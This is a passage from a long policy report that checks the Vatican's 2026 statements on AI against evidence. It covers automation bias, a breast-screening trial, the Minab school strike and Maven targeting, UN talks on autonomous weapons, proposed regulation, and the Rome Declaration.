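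The same thing happens in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the researchers supplied recommendations that favoured one race, participants followed that preference in up to 90% of cases. A person kept in the hiring process as a safeguard against biased software may therefore approve its biased choices instead of correcting them.

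### Breast screening and the benefits of AI

Leo also said, and Parolin repeated, that scientists and engineers are working on technologies "capable of alleviating immense suffering". Breast screening is a good test of this claim because there is a large randomised trial, and because the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues might lead readers to expect a bad result.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. About 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, an AI system first scored each X-ray for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked.

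Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screenings, which would suggest that the AI-supported readings had missed them. With AI, 12% fewer appeared, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

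The trial doesn't yet show that fewer women die. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The researchers also tested only one AI system in one country and did not record the women's ethnicity, so they cannot say whether it works equally well for everyone, a question Obermeyer's study raises.

These results are compatible with automation bias. People who defer to a system that is right far more often than wrong will do better on average, although they will also let through more of its mistakes. Deference becomes dangerous when the system is often wrong, when its errors fall on one group, or when nobody finds out about them afterwards. Swedish doctors found out about errors because they followed the women for two years. Nobody does similar follow-up for applicants who are unfairly rejected or people whom a military database wrongly lists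 as targets.

### From recommending targets to attacking them

Leo's remark about weapons that people can hardly govern applies to only one end of the range of military AI, and much of the public debate confuses that end with the other.

- **Recommending targets.** Software combines satellite images, intercepted signals and reports, then suggests what to attack. People decide and people fire. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, works this way.
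- **Completing an attack that a person has begun.** A pilot picks out a vehicle, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both sides use such drones in Ukraine.
- **Firing under supervision.** Some ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them on. A sailor can stop them but may have only seconds to do so.
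- **Selecting and attacking alone.** After launch, the weapon searches an area and strikes whatever matches its description of a target. Israel's Harpy, which has existed since the 1990s, does this with enemy radars.

Autonomous weapons, in the strict sense, choose and attack a target without further human action. They exist, but the established examples mostly attack machines such as radars and missiles. The evidence that they have been used against people is poor. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a drone had killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

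### The school in Minab

The deadliest known error in an AI-supported military campaign occurred in one that used AI to make recommendations. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. Just Security, an American journal on law and security, describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room.

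A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead in the Minab strike, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 180.

Reports agree fairly well on the original mistake. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US records still listed it as military. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late.

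The role of AI is the disputed part. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said the base had probably been on such a list for years before the war, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. They thought AI might have prevented the disaster, since an internet search would have turned up the school and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

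In Bloomberg's later account, which EconoTimes summarises, software played a larger part. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said Maven used the outdated label and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Congress had created a Pentagon office for that work, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut it back sharply, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

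In a third account, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated alerts that the intelligence was out of date, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people who say that better software would have caught the error are too optimistic, because the existing software had already flagged the problem.

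These accounts conflict less than the headlines do, since all three begin with a false entry that people had failed to correct. They disagree over whether Maven made the strike more likely. Maven only passed on an error if planners would have attacked the base from the old list anyway, but it contributed if its recommendation and speed led them to skip a check they would otherwise have made. The second version seems more likely, because the people who described it had seen the review, while Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But both groups were anonymous, and officers have reasons to blame Maven, and its makers have reasons to blame officers.

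The pace of the campaign makes the second version easier to believe. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If ten teams had done all the checking that day without a break, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. This is only a rough illustration, because staff had reviewed many of the targets earlier. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and there is no sign that anyone used the time saved for checking.

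Claims about Claude, the Anthropic language model that was part of Maven, need even more caution. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that it "does not directly create targets", and Albergotti's sources describe it as a tool for summarising documents. No published evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school.

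#### What officials have established

Very little of this is official. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, US officials had told reporters anonymously that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. KEYT reported that the full findings reached Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon had still not published the findings on 26 November. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is wrong. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything, and the unreleased review reportedly lists reliance on AI as one of three causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts.

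The only published official finding is in the UN mission's September report. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building, not the base next door, which fits the account of the outdated label. The finding isn't legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

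The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel budget until he releases the report, according to Amnesty International USA.

Minab is weak evidence for Leo's remark about autonomous weapons, because people approved the target and fired cruise missiles at fixed coordinates. It is better evidence for the vaguer phrase in Parolin's message, "the loss of human agency in critical areas". David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that human may have had a wrong label, a confident recommendation and very little time. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

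Militaries killed civilians by mistake long before such software existed. In 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error under pressure. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that Minab was a failure of "fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", which would apply with or without AI. These are good reasons not to blame AI alone. But when software helps a military attack many more targets in a day, wrong entries in its database do more harm.

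### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. In broad terms, its draft text would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest.

The treaty's members held a review conference in November 2026, a few weeks after Leo appealed to them. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted the states that support binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged governments during the conference to act at once so that people keep real control over when and how weapons are fired.

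The conference ended on 20 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline that can no longer be met.

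The main obstacle is that the conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty that 98 others want. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Supporters could negotiate a treaty there, or among themselves, as governments did with landmines, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might then refuse to join.

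Even a strong treaty would probably not have covered Minab. The experts' draft concerns weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention, whereas Maven only recommends targets. Even under a ban on all autonomous weapons, officers could still approve long lists of targets faster than anyone can check them.

### Which of the pope's claims hold up?

Leo's statement that algorithms "can" block access to healthcare and security because of prejudiced data is well supported. Obermeyer's study shows it for healthcare and the Dutch scandal for welfare. The British police tests show unequal error rates, though not what caused them. However, one good case is enough to show that something "can" happen. None of this evidence shows how often it happens, or whether people would make the same decisions more fairly without software. The hope that AI will relieve suffering also has good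 support in breast screening, at least for finding cancers.

His claim about employment is plausible. The experiments show that language models can prefer white-associated names and that people follow such preferences, but nobody has yet proved in court that a major commercial product discriminates. The claim would be well supported if Mobley or another applicant obtained the full screening data and it showed a large gap between equally qualified people.

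The loss of human agency is plausible too. Dratsch's experiment shows how easily people defer to AI, and the leaked accounts of Minab describe the same behaviour with far worse consequences. The Pentagon's report could greatly strengthen or weaken that case.

Leo was right that weapons are becoming more autonomous and that international law has not kept up, but his phrase "practically beyond any human reach" goes further than the evidence. People still build and launch the weapons now known, and set their limits. Governments could restrict these weapons but have not agreed to, so the phrase describes that political failure better than it describes the technology.

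Parolin's versions are the hardest to test. Almost any technology has "potential misuses", so no evidence could count against that claim. He also doesn't say who has lost agency, or since when.

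## What rules did the Holy See ask for in Geneva that week?

The Holy See asked for rules in two statements that week, but not in Parolin's 8 July message on the pope's behalf. Balestrero released the first statement on 7 July for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Petrini delivered the second on 9 July at a ministerial meeting of the WSIS Forum. These two texts are much better sources than the message for what the Vatican would like an AI law to contain.

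Balestrero spoke for the Holy See and Petrini for Vatican City State, but both answer to the pope and drew on *Magnifica Humanitas*, so it seems reasonable to consider their requests together.

### The two statements

Balestrero argued that such a profound change needs a political response "commensurate with its magnitude", according to *Holy See* (de Carvalho, 2026), a Vatican News report. He wanted human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes, and said speed and efficiency should not matter more than the effect on human lives. He also wanted automated decisions to be transparent, so people can trace responsibility from a system's developers to its deployers (the organisations that put it to use). He warned that, without ethical frameworks and capable institutions, the concentration of technology in "a few powerful corporations" could greatly amplify the harm it does.

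It is unclear whether he read the statement aloud. De Carvalho says only that he released it for the occasion, and the chairs ended that afternoon's session for governments before all the delegations on their list had spoken.

The organisers asked Petrini how countries could cooperate on AI. Vatican City State's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026) gives her full text, which is shorter than Balestrero's statement but contains more requests. She asked for norms that identify who is accountable for a decision, "solid legal frameworks" that guarantee independent oversight and adequate information for users, and appropriate regulation of data ownership. She wanted governments to involve communities and intermediary organisations, and to respect subsidiarity. She added that prudence "may require a slower pace when adopting AI".

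Neither of them revived the binding treaty that Francis had proposed in 2023. The Holy See's diplomats had already softened that request before Leo's election. On 6 May 2025 the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York said that the international community has a responsibility to regulate AI "in its many forms", which is Francis's phrase, but it spoke of common ethical principles rather than a treaty. In Geneva, Bahrain's government came closest to Francis's idea. Its minister said his country was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty.

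### What would a law have to require?

The European Union's AI Act is the most useful comparison because it covers most of the same issues in far more detail. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. The EU had planned to apply most of those requirements from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. European bodies approved the first technical standard supporting the Act only in the summer of 2026, according to participants in a discussion summarised in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Act is therefore more useful as an example of what such a law would contain than as a guide to what employers must already do.

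#### Human oversight

A legislator would first have to define a "critical" choice, which Balestrero did not do. The AI Act relies mainly on a list, which includes deciding whether someone gets a loan but not choosing which news stories a person sees. Companies can check a list to see whether the rules apply to them, but a list leaves gaps.

The law would also have to describe what the overseer does. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. The legislators also named automation bias as something overseers should watch for. But the Act does not generally require anyone to look at each decision. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to that. It restricts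 decisions that software makes without human involvement when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives people the right to have a human reconsider them.

Balestrero's wording fits either model. If an employer's software rejects 3,000 applicants, an employee would need 100 hours to spend two minutes on each, much of the time the software was supposed to save. Two minutes may also be too short to notice a mistake. A stricter law could test the overseers by slipping in cases the software got wrong and requiring the employer to publish how many they catch. This would be more useful than a rule that somebody must be present, because it would measure whether oversight works.

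His argument for oversight also doesn't fully justify it. He argued that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents", meaning that a machine can bring about a result but only a person can deserve blame for it. This implies that some person or organisation must answer for what a machine does, but not that a person must supervise its every choice. The law can hold a lift manufacturer liable for an accident without requiring an attendant in each lift. A better argument for supervision is that compensation comes too late for some mistakes, such as a wrongful arrest or a missed cancer.

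#### Traceable responsibility

Both statements include this request, which is probably the easiest to turn into law. Developers would have to document what data they used and how they tested their systems. Deployers would have to keep records of what the system recommended and what their staff did next. The AI Act requires most of this for high-risk systems, including automatic logs.

Records can help an injured person find out who was at fault, but liability law determines who pays. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone. A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could therefore use the directive, but an applicant unfairly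 rejected by biased software would have to rely on discrimination law.

Balestrero also said that responsibility must remain with "human decision-makers". If a law took this literally, a junior employee who had two minutes to question a recommendation could be held responsible, while the company that set that time limit was not. Petrini's request for norms that identify who is accountable doesn't resolve this, because a company could satisfy such norms by naming the junior employee.

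#### Independent oversight and information

Petrini did not explain whom the overseers should be independent of. Under the AI Act, national authorities can investigate and fine companies, but the developers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance before selling them. A legislator who took "independent" seriously would probably require an outside audit before the sale, at least for the most dangerous uses. This would cost more and need many more qualified auditors.

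The AI Act does more to keep people informed. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them, and they can ask for an explanation of the system's role. This settles a question the encyclical leaves open, whether a rejected applicant must be told that software was involved. The Netherlands also publishes a register of algorithms used by public bodies. Its minister told the Dialogue that the register now describes about 1,500 algorithms used by nearly 350 bodies. Other governments could copy this cheap form of transparency, though citizens still have to know that the register exists.

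#### Data ownership

Petrini's vaguest request was on data ownership, which she said "must be appropriately regulated" without saying who the owner should be. If individuals own their data, they can sell it, and poor people may have to. If states own it, governments gain a new means of surveillance. If it is a shared good, as the encyclical suggests, somebody still has to decide who may use it. EU law mostly avoids the word "ownership" and gives people specific rights, such as the right to see, correct or move their data. That is probably the wiser approach, because several people often have a fair claim to the same record. A hospital scan, for example, matters to the patient, to the doctor who must justify a diagnosis, and to researchers.

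#### Powerful companies and a slower pace

Balestrero described the concentration of corporate power as a danger but proposed no remedy. A law could block mergers, force the largest companies to open their systems to competitors, or place extra duties on the most capable models, as the AI Act does. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests another option: groups of countries could pool their computing resources to depend less on the United States and China. Each option would need different laws, and some would cost a great deal of public money.

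Petrini's remark about a slower pace is more a suggestion than a request, since she said only that prudence "may" require it. The closest rule in the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on people's rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. This assessment slows adoption a little and gives the delay a purpose. Petrini gave no such test for when an institution has waited long enough.

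### What the Global Dialogue can do

The Dialogue that Balestrero addressed is a forum for discussion and could not have adopted any of these rules. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments promised to create the Dialogue, and the General Assembly established it in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups use it to share experience on subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source AI and the gap between rich and poor countries. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that the officials who prepared the Dialogue said it should complement other initiatives, not centralise them, and that military AI falls outside its mandate.

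That limit probably explains why neither Petrini's text nor the report of Balestrero's mentions weapons, the subject on which the Holy See's position is firmest. Other speakers kept less strictly to the mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session that international law must ban "killer robots", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, also warned against letting machines make the irreversible decision to kill.

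CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. One of the co-chairs, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had put the figure at nearly 4,000 when he opened the meeting. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* noted that the leaders of the top American AI laboratories were absent from Geneva that week, so the people with the most control over the technology did not hear the discussion in person.

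The result was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador. It lists areas of "emerging convergence", including the view that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. Tammsaar had told delegates that the aim was to understand their differences better, not to eliminate them.

#### The scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence in an annual report but may not prescribe policy. It has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, also spoke at the summit that week. The members finished their preliminary report in three months and presented it on 6 July.

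They found that the world has more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, that most governance is voluntary, and that much of it happens inside companies, according to Chatham House. They also found no robust way to evaluate AI agents that act on their own. At the Dialogue, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, highlighted their finding that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Neither Balestrero nor Petrini is reported to have mentioned loss of control, which critics had already accused Leo of neglecting.

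On 19 June, before the panel's report appeared, the Holy See Mission (2026) in New York welcomed the panel's work at a meeting with Bengio and Ressa. The delegation said that rigorous assessment of AI is "an act of responsibility" and not an obstacle to progress, especially as the technology is moving faster than laws and institutions. It added that technology is "never neutral", because every system embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, and that ethics must therefore inform the design from the start.

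The panel can help with only part of that. Scientists can measure how often a police search wrongly matches Black women compared with white men. But governments have to decide what difference would be acceptable, and whether the police should use the tool at all, because measurement can't settle either question. By demanding ethics "from the outset," the Holy See tells governments when to consider these questions but doesn't give them an agreed way to answer them.

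The panel's independence is also in dispute. Jason Tucker and four colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish that the panel is independent.

#### The next meeting

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet asked for any more. The panel has a three-year mandate, so it could still be writing reports after the forum it was meant to inform has ended. Chatham House points out that a new secretary-general cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it less attention.

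It may still be useful. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree by 2027 on a minimum that includes shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. This is more modest than a treaty, but the traceable responsibility that Balestrero wants would be hard to achieve across borders without it. If a developer in one country and a hospital in another keep incompatible records, nobody can trace responsibility between them.

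### How governments' positions compare

Brookings reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. By that measure, the Holy See's statements are closer to those of civil society groups than to those of governments.

#### The United States

The US government's position was furthest from the Holy See's. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The administration still sent a representative to the Dialogue. She argued that voluntary cooperation is the only approach to AI security that is "agile enough", because companies know the state and direction of AI development and governments do not, according to the automatic transcript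 in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

The administration accepts some uses of government power over AI. It had recently held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Brookings reports that many of its partners in Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains, now want reassurance about their access to American models. A State Department official also saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). This gives a Vatican diplomat a narrow but practical opening, because wrongful arrests and unfair refusals of care are real-world harms.

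Kratsios also argued that AI governance must remain local, according to New Kerala's *US Rejects Global AI Control, Pushes Sovereign Tech Stack at Delhi Summit* (2026). This sounds like subsidiarity, and a Catholic supporter of the administration could fairly cite that principle against a global regulator. But subsidiarity also requires higher levels of authority to help when lower ones cannot cope. A small country can make rules for its own hospitals, but it can't inspect a model that a foreign company trained abroad and could withdraw at any time. By the Holy See's own principle, then, some matters need international rules, though its statements do not specify which.

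#### China

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. The Holy See also prefers multilateral institutions. But Petrini considered independent oversight and the rights of individuals against their governments central, and the ministry's account of Jia's remarks includes nothing about either. A strong emphasis on sovereignty could make both harder to secure.

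China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that no Western countries had joined.

#### The European Union

The EU was the Holy See's closest ally on the content of rules. Its representative, Roberto Viola, told the Dialogue that European law puts people's dignity and rights at the centre and intervenes only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). But he also promoted an "AI-first approach" in which companies adopt AI throughout production. The EU therefore disagrees with Petrini about the pace of adoption almost as much as the United States does. The EU and the United States differ mainly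 about whether regulation speeds adoption by creating trust or slows it by creating costs.

#### Lower-income countries

Ministers from lower-income countries agreed with much of what Balestrero said. Pakistan's national policy keeps "ultimate legal responsibility" with humans, and Mozambique's minister warned against leaving AI to a few countries and "a handful of corporations". Mali's minister said southern countries have a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse their own data, which is one possible answer to the ownership question Petrini left open.

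But their main concern was money. Uganda's minister said Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise". Zimbabwe and others backed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power. Guterres plans to propose the fund to the General Assembly. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

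Petrini's text doesn't mention the fund or any other financing. This is surprising, since Parolin raised unequal access to technology in his message to the 2025 summit, and independent oversight is expensive. A government that can't afford auditors will either leave the rules unenforced or accept whatever the foreign supplier tells it. The Holy See could support the fund without changing its other requests, and doing so would probably win it more allies than another appeal to principles.

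Slower adoption also means something different in these countries, where fewer people use AI to begin with. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Dialogue that 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, compared with 15% in the South, and that the gap is growing. The figures are Microsoft's, and the company profits when AI use rises. But few ministers from the South would dispute that the gap is growing, and most had come to ask for AI sooner.

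### The case against heavier regulation

Suppose a rural district in Malawi has an X-ray machine but no radiologist, and the health ministry can buy software that reads the images. Together, the Vatican's requests would require the ministry to have a trained person to oversee each critical reading, records from the developer, an independent inspector and perhaps more time. It has none of these. Without the software, nobody would read the patients' X-rays, and some patients would die while the ministry looked for an inspector. Malawi's minister described a similar problem to the Dialogue. He said his country lacks the scale of richer ones but must meet "the same high standards", so it must either accept unacceptable risks or be left behind.

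The problem is worse if, as the American argument holds, officials understand AI less than the companies do. Such officials will tend to write rules for last year's systems, and a rule is harder to update than a product. A mistake in a global rule also does more damage than one in a national law, because it affects everyone and leaves no other countries' laws to compare it with. Global rules also give a say to governments that censor their citizens, which is one reason the White House opposes them. Regulators hear much more about the harm they failed to prevent than about the harm their caution caused, because nobody can identify the patients a delayed tool would have saved.

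Balestrero replied that the Holy See does not want limits on AI as "obstacles for their own sake". He said good governance is needed to direct technical progress towards the good of all humanity. Petrini similarly described a slower pace as "responsible care for the human family", not opposition to progress.

This answers an accusation that regulators want obstacles for their own sake, which hardly any do. The serious objection is that a well-meant rule can still leave the patient in Malawi without a diagnosis.

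Others at the Dialogue offered a more substantial defence. Guterres argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and Viola said there will be no adoption without trust. But Guterres also said AI had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took fifteen. Most of those people evidently did not wait for regulation. The argument from trust is stronger for hospitals, courts and welfare offices, where the person affected doesn't choose the software and can't stop using it if it fails.

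The American argument assumes that companies know far more than governments about what their systems can do. The best reply is that, if so, governments have good reason to make companies disclose what they know. Voluntary cooperation works only as long as each company wants to cooperate, and Olah had said at the Vatican in May that commercial pressure can conflict with doing the right thing. Tallinn argued in Geneva that most of the danger comes from the race to build more capable systems, and most of the benefit from using existing ones well. If he is right, governments should slow development before they slow adoption, which is nearly the reverse of what Petrini suggested.

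Some of the Vatican's requests would work better than others in the Malawi case. A record of who built the software, which patients they tested it on and who answers for its errors would cost the ministry little, because the developer would do most of the work. It might also show that nobody had tested the software on people like those in the district. But the plainest meaning of human oversight for "every critical choice" is that a qualified person must confirm every reading, and that rule would prevent the district from using the software. The Holy See could avoid this by accepting lighter oversight where no specialist is available, such as having a doctor elsewhere check a sample of the readings each week, but neither statement discusses this option.

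## What followed, and can a papal statement change opinion or policy?

In the five months after the Geneva summit, Leo XIV and his officials spoke about AI at several other meetings, and politicians and technology leaders quoted his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. No government, company or UN text appears to have cited the message of 8 July. This is not surprising, since Parolin wrote it to direct people to the encyclical.

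### The laureates at Castel Gandolfo

Six days after the message, more than 200 people met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly organised the meeting with a dozen institutions and the Domus Communis Foundation, whose president, Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, is a retired Vatican diplomat. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists Nobel winners in peace, medicine, economics and physics among the participants, along with nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Maria Ressa, who had presented the UN scientific panel's work in Geneva the week before, also took part.

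The first two days consisted of expert panels and working groups. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since the 1950s, was a partner. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes a recurring difficulty in defining "meaningful human control" when AI also affects the information that people rely on. A president with ten minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real would formally be in control, but software might have produced the warning, the estimate of its reliability and the list of responses.

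On 16 July, participants presented the Rome Declaration at Rome's city hall. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, says over a dozen laureates signed it. They included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The full text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), contains these requests, among others:

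- Governments should adopt a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. No automated system should make the final decision to launch.
- Nobody should start fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless people can monitor the process and halt it.
- AI developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models do not follow them.
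- Governments and companies should make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI development, with ways to verify that everyone complies.
- Nuclear-armed states should negotiate the elimination of their weapons within an agreed period.

Mares reports in *Nobel laureates call pope’s encyclical a ‘clarion call’* that the first request is for a treaty banning AI from nuclear launch systems, but the declaration's wording is weaker. A government could use AI to analyse satellite warnings and argue that this was not reckless. The declaration also does not specifically address autonomous weapons other than nuclear ones, although Vatican Media's longer title for it, reproduced in ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, mentions them.

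The participants went further than Leo on two points. They wanted companies to develop AI more slowly, while he had asked society to adopt it more slowly. They also addressed the possibility of losing control of AI systems, which critics had accused him of neglecting.

Nobody at the meeting could commit a government to the declaration. Several cardinals spoke there, and Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for Rome, praised the declaration, but there is no sign that the Holy See signed it as a state. Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, called it "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

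#### Did the encyclical lead to the meeting?

Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago astrophysicist who spoke at the signing, called the gathering "a lived example of the encyclical", and Vatican Media said the encyclical had inspired it. But many of these concerns predated the encyclical. Nobel laureates had met in Chicago in July 2025 to discuss preventing nuclear war, and had already asked governments for more dialogue on the military implications of AI. Arranging a meeting of 200 people in the seven weeks after Leo published the encyclical would also have been hard. *Magnifica Humanitas* therefore probably influenced the meeting's language and publicity more than the decision to hold it.

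The declaration cites the encyclical, though it misspells the title as "Magnifica Hunitas". The participants also adopted Leo's phrase "unarmed and disarming peace", from his first public words as pope.

In late July, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). None of the published accounts connects these calls to the pope. Staff from all three companies had been at Castel Gandolfo, but Clarke says only that the July statement came soon afterwards.

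### What the pope and Parolin said next

Leo became more critical in August, when he addressed Catholic legislators. He told them that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Legislators can introduce bills, so they were a more useful audience for a political argument than most visitors to a technology fair.

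On 16 September Parolin spoke about AI at the Italian Parliament and called for the common rules he had left out of the Geneva message. According to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*, he said the future of humanity was at stake, worried that some countries wanted to "go it alone", and asked that the rules be made with "everyone's involvement". His restraint in July evidently had more to do with the occasion than with his own opinions.

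Five days later, Father Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, read a message from Leo to AI4Peace, a conference on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. The conference ran from 20 to 22 September at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. The speakers included the American economist Jeffrey Sachs and Francisco Rojas Aravena, rector of the UN's University for Peace, as Reuters reported in *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

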